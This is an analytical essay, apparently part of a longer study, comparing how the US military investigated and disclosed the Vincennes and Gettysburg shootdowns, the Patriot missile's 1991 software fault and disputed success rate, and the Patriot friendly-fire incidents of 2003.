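Fogarty recommended giving a stronger role to the officer who coordinated the air picture and relieving the captain's air defence adviser of radio duties. Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm any important report, such as a change in an aircraft's altitude, that arrives just as the captain is about to fire. Crist suggested that the Navy test how stress affects crews and build the results into its battle simulations. The Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress.

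The recommendations on displays were less detailed. Crowe asked the Navy to look for a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to put the most important information where the captain could see it without looking back and forth between displays. He had reached this view after visiting a mock-up of the Aegis control room with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, which he said they had both seen with inexperienced eyes. Carlucci sent the approved recommendations to the Navy for action.

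### Redactions, a withdrawn censure and the 1992 dispute

When the U.S. Department of Defense released the report in 1988, it redacted the name of the missile whose range worried the captain. A later release identifies the missile as the Maverick but still omits the names of most of the crew, some of the ranges in the ship's automated rules, and part of the test for treating an aircraft as commercial. Some of these redactions have an obvious military purpose. For example, an attacker who knew the test could imitate an airliner.

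The 1988 version also contains a paragraph, missing from the later one, about an officer whom Crist had censured. Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure, partly because he did not think the officer was culpable. The censure was also a private letter, meant to teach the officer something without affecting his career, and Crowe thought public attention had made this impossible. Carlucci withdrew it. The released text does not show the officer's name, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named an officer faulted for not verifying what he told the captain.

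This is unusually direct evidence of an effect of publicity, because the official who recommended the change gave publicity as a reason. The effect also went against what supporters of disclosure would expect, because it removed a mild penalty meant to help an officer learn.

The official account came under attack again in July 1992, when *Newsweek* published "Sea of Lies" by John Barry and Roger Charles (listed in US Deadly Events' *1988 — July 3, USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655*). They argued that Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters and that the Navy had covered this up. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing the same month, Crowe, by then retired, defended the investigation and denied a cover-up.

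Fogarty had recorded that Vincennes entered Iran's territorial waters during the gunboat fight. The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue attackers there if they remained an imminent threat, so this was not necessarily a breach. But the paragraph reporting it carried a classification marking, which the Pentagon later struck out. Classification kept the ship's location from the public, though investigators had reported it to their superiors. It is hard to see what secret this protected, since Iran's gunboats were there. The omission gave critics good reason to wonder what else the public version left out.

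### How Gettysburg fired on its own side

Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was firing missiles and drones at ships. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi positions, and the Houthis struck back sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

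Much of the equipment that should have identified the returning jets was unreliable. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), Dhruv Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who analysed the redacted report, counts an average of eleven serious IFF faults a day in the preceding week. In the last five hours, Shukla adds, the system failed and restarted five times, and no one reported it to the strike group. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. UTC, according to Air Force Times. A third system, which pools radar data from ships and aircraft, was also out of action. Eyer believes it would have prevented the shooting if it had been working.

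The ship had also spent little time with the group it was defending. Investigators found that Gettysburg had operated with the carrier on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days for lack of a refuelling ship. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike, and its crew had a few printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

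As the last jets came back to the carrier, a new watch team took over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre. The operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land safely, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was having problems. Some of the team believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. When two unknown tracks appeared, they took them for cruise missiles.

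Gettysburg fired its first missile at about 11:25 p.m. UTC, at an F/A-18 that had descended to 2,000 feet and had already contacted the carrier's landing controllers. The two crew members thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected. Less than a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second jet, five miles behind the first. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet before hitting the sea. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

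Under the Navy's system of "command by negation", Gettysburg could fire on its own authority unless a superior stopped it, and its superiors on the carrier had a chance to do so. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed signs that one of the supposed missiles was friendly, and then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have come too late for the first jet, but the investigation found that the admiral in command should have stopped the shot at the second.

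### What the Navy published about Gettysburg

The Navy released the 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, almost a year after the shootdown, along with reports on three other accidents during the same deployment. The public already knew part of the story from an account that one of the airmen who ejected had written for squadron mates and a third party had posted on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw little accountability and no action to prevent a repeat.

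US Central Command's first statement mentioned only the lost jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The published report confirmed the near miss and disclosed the third aircraft. Investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also concluded that sailors and officers across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not speak up forcefully enough.

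This was the most heavily redacted of the four reports, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The Navy removed many of the conclusions, the names of those responsible and any punishments. Asked about discipline, a senior official told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The captain had left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, which can mean a dismissal or an ordinary handover, and The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour. Readers of the redacted report cannot tell whether his departure was a penalty.

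Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended giving the report to dozens of Navy units and commands so they could change their policies and practices. Those units could use the report without its being made public, but foreign armed forces generally needed a public version. Shukla's article is an example of such foreign use. It compares the shooting with an American Patriot battery's destruction of a British jet in 2003, and warns India against putting different authorities in charge of air defence and airspace control. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the reports should be published because lawmakers and the public needed to know whether shortfalls in funding for maintenance and training had contributed.

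### Which changes came before publication

In both cases the Navy had started making changes before it released the report.

| | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Time from shootdown to publication | 47 days | Almost a year |
| Changes made or ordered before publication | A revised radio warning; correction of the rule on tracks from Iran and of the test for commercial aircraft | Fewer flights and stricter air defence procedures; Aegis software repairs; 15 training initiatives |
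| Work outstanding at publication | Better displays; study of stress | The remaining software repairs; lessons for other commands |

Crist announced the correction to the rule on Iranian tracks on 5 August 1988, two weeks before the report came out. By then the task force had revised its radio warning, and Crist rejected one of Fogarty's recommendations because he considered the revision good enough. The investigation and the officers who read it internally can explain these changes.

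After the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy sharply reduced flights and tightened its air defence procedures, according to Shukla. The repairs to Aegis took longer. On the day of the release, officials told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported. They had found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and were still working through the backlog. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to bring lessons from accidents into training.

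These dates do not rule out an effect of publicity. The public learned about the airliner within days and about the loss of the F/A-18 at once, so the Navy was under pressure before it published either report. The airmen's account and Eyer's criticisms had also been circulating for months before December 2025, but nobody has shown that either led to a particular repair. Readers of the official reports probably did not cause the earliest fixes, although the prospect of publication may have sped them up.

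It is harder to tell what happened to the display recommendations. Carlucci's approval required the Navy to consider them but did not by itself change any screen. Continued public attention might have helped most here, because redesigning a control room takes years.

### What happened again after 36 years

Rules inclined both crews to see an unidentified aircraft as a threat. Vincennes had its rule on tracks from Iran. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, Eyer writes, ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such rules, a missing or misread signal can be enough for a crew to fire on a harmless aircraft.

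In both cases, someone had the right answer about the aircraft but could not get it to the captain in time. One officer on Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. USS Sides had judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Eyer writes that in 2024 at least one person on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but was not persistent enough to be heard. Crowe had asked in 1988 for better discipline on voice circuits.

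Both ships also had good training records. Vincennes held the Navy's top readiness ratings, though it had left early for the Gulf and missed two exercises that ships normally completed first. Gettysburg had finished all its required training, but Eyer says its performance would have counted as a failure twenty years earlier. He blames a shortage of cruisers, which made it hard for the Navy to hold one back.

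The two failures differed, however. The Vincennes's radar tracked the airliner accurately, but the crew misread or ignored the data. The Gettysburg's crew did not realise their data was incomplete. Displaying an aircraft's height more clearly, as Crowe proposed, would not have fixed a faulty IFF system, so the 2024 shooting is weak evidence that the Navy ignored the 1988 report. It is stronger evidence that crews still had trouble questioning a mistaken identification under pressure.

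### Whether the reports blamed crews too much

Critics can argue that both investigations concentrated on people and criticised the design too little. Crowe stated that Aegis performed as designed, but that does not show that the design was good. The range gate did not follow its target, and the large screens could not show height. But the men who reported a descent or passed the report on had the correct height available on their consoles, and the air defence officer had only to look at his. It seems that the design made the mistake easier to make and harder for others to notice, but that the crew still had the means to catch it.

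The objection is stronger for Gettysburg. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's announcement, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion. It does not mention the IFF system or Link 16. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failure had contributed, although the same article described the IFF malfunction. Someone who read only the announcement would not know that the Navy was repairing software on other ships because of that malfunction.

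Eyer, who wrote before the release and relied on unnamed sources, goes further. He says the Navy's engineers rushed out a version of Aegis with serious known faults and did not tell the ship about them. In his account, three kinds of message could get stuck in the software: Link 16 identity messages, Mode 5 answers and reports from operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. One operator had identified the jet this way and pressed a button to report it, but the report never got through. Eyer says engineers had known since 2021 that such reports could get stuck.

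Officials have since confirmed part of this, including the fleet-wide IFF fault and other Aegis software problems that put crews at risk. They have not publicly confirmed that the engineers knew about the faults that mattered that night and kept them from the crew, and the redactions prevent outsiders from finding out. If the engineers did, much of the responsibility would move from the captain to the people who approved the software.

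But the crew had plenty of reason to distrust the IFF system even without a warning from the engineers. It had been failing about eleven times a day, and the strike group's standing orders required it to be fully operational. If Gettysburg had reported the faults, the admiral could have required extra checks before any launch. The Navy blamed the captain but also paid for software repairs, so emphasizing human error does not necessarily leave the equipment unfixed.

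If Eyer is right, the engineers knew about software faults that the ship's crew did not, and the crew knew about IFF failures that the strike group did not. A restricted message from the engineers to the crew, or from the crew to the strike group, could have prevented the shooting without any public disclosure.

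## The Patriot missile in 1991: a published software fault and a disputed success rate

The US Army's Patriot missile system caused two public disputes after the 1991 Gulf War. The first was about a software fault that stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from firing at an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Army engineers had already written the correction, so publicity about the fault cannot have prompted it. The second dispute was about how many Scuds Patriots had destroyed in the rest of the war. It is better evidence about the effects of disclosure, because the Army lowered its claims while outsiders were publicly challenging them.

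### How the battery at Dhahran lost its target

The fullest public account of the failure is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe, and expected each battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place to guard airfields, ports and cities against Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as the original targets.

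When a Patriot's radar detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The computer then processes radar signals only from the range gate, a small region around that point. Patriot's computer moves the range gate itself, whereas an operator on the Vincennes had to move it by hand. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile and the battery does not fire.

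Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the system on. To predict a position, the computer had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth never ends in binary (0.000110011001100...), just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short.

GAO does not write out the binary, but its figures match a value of one tenth cut off after 23 binary places. This value is too small by about 0.000000095, so the clock lost roughly a tenth of a millionth of a second at every tick. After 100 hours it had ticked 3.6 million times:

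3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels almost 700 metres in that time. GAO's table shows how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After eight hours the gate had shifted by 20%. Army officials said that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which GAO calculated would take about 20 hours. The shift at Dhahran was about 250%. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. This is faster than the 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,700 metres a second) given elsewhere in the audit, but it fits the speed that *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, gives for Iraq's modified Scuds.

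The GAO audit explains how a tiny rounding error grew, but not exactly where in the program it caused the failure. Two clock readings taken a moment apart have almost the same error, so the error should nearly cancel when a computer subtracts one from the other. GAO does not say why this did not happen in Patriot.

### Two weeks of warning

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February 1991 | The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, receives Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours |
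| 16 February | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 February | The office warns users that "very long run times" can shift the range gate and says new software is coming |
| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks; the battery has been running for more than 100 hours |
| 26 February | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |
| May 1991 | Newspapers report that the Army blames a computer failure |
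| July 1991 | The Pentagon tells Congress that the battery had software problems |
| 27 February 1992 | GAO releases its audit |

The Israelis found the drift because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders but decided not to use them for fear of causing a shutdown. The Army then assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. Its engineers corrected the software without working out how long a battery could run before the error made it useless, although they could have calculated this from the Israeli data.

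Army officials blamed the ten-day delivery on the difficulty of arranging flights and trucks in wartime. But the crew at Dhahran could have avoided the fault without new software by turning the Patriot off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The message of 21 February did not define "very long", and officials told GAO they had not thought more detailed guidance was necessary. An instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the range gate close to the target.

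Internal sharing therefore worked between Israel and Huntsville but failed between Huntsville and Dhahran. The crew could have received better advice without anyone outside the military knowing about the fault, and a public warning during the war might have helped Iraq. Better advice would not necessarily have saved the soldiers. The battery would probably have tracked the Scud and fired, but its chance of destroying the warhead depends on Patriot's real success rate.

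### What publication added

The day after the strike, a Pentagon spokesman said he was certain the investigation's results would be made public. By 21 May the press had the main finding but not a clear explanation (Los Angeles Times, *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*). According to a summary posted online (Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*), *Aviation Week* said in June that the Scud had flown faster than the software allowed for. That explanation would have led engineers to widen the software's speed limits, whereas the clock error called for testing the system over many days of continuous running.

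GAO staff checked the Army's conclusion by examining the relevant programs and machine instructions, and checked the correction by doing the key calculations themselves. The audit also reported that an endurance test had since been run to look for other problems caused by long periods of operation. The test took place before the audit was released, so the published audit cannot have prompted it, but the deaths, the press reports or GAO's own questions might have.

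The audit's main contribution to software engineering was a well-documented example that anyone could study. Within two months of its release, programmers in an online discussion were arguing over whether the choice of language and hardware had contributed to the failure (Hefley (1992), in *Re: Patriot Missile Software Problem*). Indiana University's *P415 Reading Assignment* tells students to read the audit and trace the causes of the failure, starting with the most immediate. Course slides from Michigan Tech (2009) attribute the failure to the faulty conversion, the vague warning, and the lack of any requirement for the system to run for more than 100 hours.

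This is good evidence that publication spread the lesson to people an Army memo would never have reached, but weak evidence that weapons got better. Nobody has shown that a weapons programme added an endurance test because its managers read about Dhahran. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, published after the Patriot audit, still described poorly defined requirements as a recurring problem in defence software and found that testing was often flawed.

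### Why so many explosions looked like hits

A Patriot of the 1991 type explodes near its target and sprays metal pellets. A missile that finds no target blows itself up for safety, so television viewers saw a flash in either case.

The crews' displays could also be misleading. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992), a "probable kill" signal meant only that the missile had exploded near the target's predicted position. The computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a good chance of destroying the warhead.

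Iraq had also lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and they tended to break apart on the way down. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched went after debris or false targets. An Army general told Congress in March 1991 that American batteries were launching automatically, while the Israelis wanted to launch manually. Manual control could have saved missiles only if the operators could tell a warhead from debris, and an Israeli study during the war found that the Patriot system could not distinguish them.

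### The Army's shrinking claims

The official success rate fell repeatedly between February 1991 and April 1992, and the meaning of success changed too.

| Date | Claim or finding | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush: 41 of 42 | Scuds "intercepted" |
| March 1991 | Army: 45 of 47 | Scuds "successfully intercepted" |
| December 1991 | Army: over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Warheads destroyed, disabled or diverted from the defended area |
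| April 1992 | Army: 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | Scuds hit, though not necessarily destroyed |
| April 1992 | Army: 25% overall | Warheads destroyed, with high confidence |
| September 1992 | GAO: about 9% overall | Engagements with strong evidence of a destroyed warhead |

Sources disagree on the overall success rate the Army claimed in April 1992. The House committee put it at 52%. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by a panel the American Physical Society appointed, gives 59%. The two regional rates combine to 59% if Patriots engaged about 28 Scuds over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, as the panel estimated.

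These numbers mattered for both missile defence funding and the safety of troops. Bush had called Patriot "proof positive that missile defense works". Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, written for Congress's research service, says that the missile's apparent success helped to justify more money for missile defence. The House committee warned that troops in a later war might rely on protection they did not have.

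At a hearing on 7 April 1992, Davis said that a major source of the 70% overall rate in the Army's February assessment was a spreadsheet. An Army office had compiled it from telephone calls to keep itself informed during the war. In several cases, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The spreadsheet's manager said he had never meant it as an analysis of performance.

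The other main source was a single engineer's draft report on ground damage. The engineer had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when soldiers had often already filled in the craters and removed the debris. The draft covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, and one photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead was of a fuel tank. The report counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless someone had found damage on the ground, even though some units had not looked for any.

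Hildreth found only one claimed warhead kill with credible data at every stage, from the Scud's launch to the inspection of the ground. He also questioned the Army's reliance on memory, citing the Vincennes, whose tapes showed that an operator who remembered pressing the correct button a few times had pressed the wrong one 23 times. The public record of one weapon's failure thus helped a congressional analyst question claims about another.

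GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, a September 1992 audit, looked more closely at the 25% of engagements in which the Army was most confident of success. It found strong evidence of success in about 9% of all engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. The other 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. In GAO's view, the Army had not collected the data needed to tell whether Patriot had succeeded or failed in the remaining cases.

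### Postol and the television footage

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former Navy adviser, started the public argument with an article in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92. He used Israeli newspaper reports to compare the damage before and after Patriots arrived. Mitchell (2000) reports in *Placebo Defense* that Postol found the number of damaged apartments tripled and injuries per Scud attack rose by almost half during the period of Patriot defence. Sullivan and colleagues note that the increase in damage was not statistically significant, so it does not show that Patriots made things worse. But the increase was hard to reconcile with the 96% success rate the Army had claimed in March 1991.

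Postol's colleague George Lewis then noticed that supposed hits looked like misses when he played television footage in slow motion. Postol presented this evidence at the April hearing in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*. By autumn he had counted 31 visible attempts to intercept a Scud. He classed 24 as clear misses, and in the other seven the fireball covered the target. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, say the footage also shows a few Patriots hitting Scuds without destroying the warhead.

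Critics objected to relying on television cameras, which record 30 frames a second, while the Army films its missile tests at 120 to 250. A Scud could keep moving between frames, so a Patriot that exploded in front of it could appear to have exploded behind it. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified at the hearing, said that television would always show a late explosion for this reason. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), a letter to a member of Congress, reported experts' further objections that one camera cannot measure depth and that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. GAO concluded that the tapes could not establish how many Scuds Patriots had hit, although it had not done its own technical review of them.

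Sullivan and colleagues examined these objections in detail and found them "largely wanting". They accepted that the footage could not give an exact miss distance, but it could give a minimum. At a height of 10 to 12 kilometres, a Scud moved about 70 metres between frames. Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only if the gap between the warhead and the centre of the fireball, in the first frame to show the fireball, was at least three times the distance the warhead moved between frames. Since the Patriot could have exploded just after the previous frame, the panel allowed for one frame of movement:

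(3 − 1) × 70 = 140 metres

A Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres of a Scud to be lethal. Filming from an angle makes the gap between them look shorter than it is, so it cannot make a near miss look like a distant one. The slow frame rate would matter if many explosions had been just outside the lethal distance, but in every case either the gap was large or the fireball covered the Scud.

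The possibility that some footage was spliced is harder to dismiss, though Lewis and Postol used unedited tapes where they could and often had footage of the same engagement from two cameras. Their later work covered 27 to 29 of about 44 engagements, so it cannot rule out successes that nobody filmed. Zimmerman and engineers from Raytheon, which made the Patriot, also argued in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that Lewis and Postol defined success in a way that made a finding of failure almost certain.

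Defenders of Patriot cited a different kind of evidence, the lack of devastation on the ground. Charles Zraket, another witness, argued that a Scud carried enough explosive to demolish most houses, so something must have prevented catastrophic damage in Israel and eastern Saudi Arabia. This inference is reasonable for a dense city but much weaker for Scuds that came down in the desert or the sea. The House committee also found that some Scuds that nobody had fired at landed as duds.

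Israel's military assessments are probably the best check on both sides' claims, because Israeli forces inspected impact sites quickly and had some recorded data. The former defence minister Moshe Arens and the wartime chief of staff Dan Shomron said in 1993 that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Their statements and the footage make a low success rate there much more likely than the Army's 40%. The rate in Saudi Arabia is less certain because investigators searched the ground less thoroughly.

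### The attempt to classify a published article

Raytheon officials argued that Postol's article relied on classified material. Postol had a security clearance and had attended two classified briefings at the company, but he said he had used only public footage and newspaper reports. The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him* reports that a Defense Department investigator came to his office in March 1992, told him that the published article was considered classified, and said he could lose his clearance if he discussed his findings in public.

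Postol testified anyway, and John Conyers, the committee's chairman, asked military witnesses why the article had been classified. A week later the Pentagon dropped the case, saying it could not determine whether Postol had used secrets or his own knowledge of physics. An Army spokesman denied any attempt at intimidation.

The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in stopping a consultant from publishing what he had learned in secret briefings. But the article had been in print for months, so banning Postol from discussing it could do little to hide its contents from Iraq. The ban could, however, have kept him from testifying at a congressional hearing. He had a similar dispute with the Pentagon in 2000, when, according to GAO, its missile defence organisation classified a letter he had written to the White House alleging fraud in a later programme.

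The Army's scores for each engagement stayed classified, which limited the debate. Sullivan and colleagues could not compare the Army's verdict on a particular Scud with the footage of it. They also point out that no official had ever asked for a closed session to explain the findings.

Wartime secrecy about Patriot's failures is easier to defend than secrecy after the war. The United States wanted to keep Israel from joining the war, and Mitchell thinks the apparent interceptions helped by calming the Israeli public. He calls the official claims strategic deception. The House committee, however, thought that Bush and his field commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, probably did not know that their claims were false. The need to reassure Israel ended with the war, but two weeks later the Army was still claiming 45 interceptions out of 47.

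### What changed in scoring

Hildreth objected that the Army had scored each engagement as a warhead kill, a "mission kill" (a Scud diverted without significant damage to the defended area) or no kill, with no way to record doubt. He suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown". The Army's second study partly addressed this by grading its evidence as high, medium or low confidence and scoring two engagements as unknown. The Army also stopped using the telephone spreadsheet, collected more records from individual units, and sent a team to Israel to resolve differences between the US and Israeli assessments.

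Most of this work was under way before the April hearing. Project officials told GAO that they had recognised the weaknesses themselves, but Major General Jay Garner testified that the Army had redone its evaluation after the committee's staff began investigating. The staff learned about the spreadsheet and the missing ground searches from classified files, which Postol's readers could not see. Public criticism probably helped to interest Congress. The Patriot case therefore supports combining publicity with confidential access more than it supports publication alone.

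The Army again claimed a perfect record for the Patriot after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, replied that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches and nine interceptions. Both claims could be true if Patriots had fired at only nine missiles, so the dispute was again about what to count.

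Better data recording would settle more of these arguments than better definitions would. The Patriots of 1991 had no built-in data recorder. They had one by 2003, but Postol told The Register (*Patriot missile*, 2004) that it had apparently not been running on the battery that shot down a British jet in March 2003.

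## The Patriot friendly-fire investigations of 2003

The British jet was one of two friendly aircraft that American Patriot batteries shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. The clock error at Dhahran had stopped a battery from firing at a real missile, whereas in 2003 the batteries fired because their computers displayed missiles that were not there. Several American and British bodies investigated these events, but the public could read only some of their findings, so it is possible to compare what different readers knew. The Army changed how crews controlled Patriot and trained on it. The dates and officials' explanations suggest that most of these changes started inside the military, before the main findings came out.

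### Three incidents in eleven days

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew's display showed it coming straight at them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

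The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured no one, AP reported. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, said the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one. On 2 April a Patriot battery launched two missiles near Karbala and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The battery had been tracking what appeared to be an Iraqi ballistic missile.

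American Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the invasion: nine Iraqi missiles and the two friendly aircraft. The friendly aircraft made up 18% of the targets, a rate that *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calls unacceptable. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the soldiers who use it.) A summary of a "60 Minutes" television report, *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), gives three out of twelve, apparently counting the F-16, although the battery never fired at it.

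The 18% is the share of launches that were mistakes, so it depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriots had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 2% of launches. The risk to any one flight was much lower. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. But the Defense Science Board noted that some 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

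### What the computer left to the crew

Patriot's computer classifies an object partly by its flight path and partly by whether it answers an identification (IFF) signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered many models from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began to descend. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

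The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted Mode 4 signal, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, but the codes might not have saved the Tornado if its equipment had no power.

The crew also knew little about what else was in the sky. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact with battalion headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that its crew had no direct link to headquarters. The board thought a crew with a wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

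In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode came from Safeguard. Safeguard was built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much easier to make.

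When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War, because people cannot carry out every step of a ballistic missile engagement in time. Hawley mainly criticizes the mode for being nearly all-or-nothing and giving operators few chances to influence the computer's decision.

The RAF board said the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, but Hawley gives less than ten seconds. A minute might have been enough to consult the neighbouring battery. The board found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

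### How an order to get ready launched two missiles

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave commanders a second look at each target, but only if everyone remembered that a launcher returned to ready could fire automatically.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the reported target and found the F/A-18 instead.

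Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had published a similar account thirteen years earlier. He had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) relies on unnamed Army sources for its account of the event. They said that the operators could have called up the target's speed, which would have distinguished a jet from a missile, but that the Patriots launched before anyone could check. Another battery, about 100 miles further south, received an order to fire at White's lead aircraft. Its officers had more time, looked at the flight data and held fire.

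The official summary, published in December 2004, was much less informative. It said that two batteries and the command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile, which made them all more confident, and that the centre had then ordered the launch. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the summary did not explain why they made this mistake. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but that the summary gave no details. The summary also did not disclose that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

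The public and internal accounts also differ on blame. US Central Command, which ran the war, said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. He thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Who could read which findings

| Record | Public access | Causes emphasised | Remedies |
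|---|---|---|---|
| US Army board of inquiry | Classified; Hawley later quoted parts | Training by "rote drills"; too much faith in technology | Reconsider how expert crews need to be |
| RAF board of inquiry | Six-page summary, May 2004 | Eight factors, including Patriot's criteria, crew training and the Tornado's IFF | Better IFF checks and cockpit warnings; closer airspace planning |
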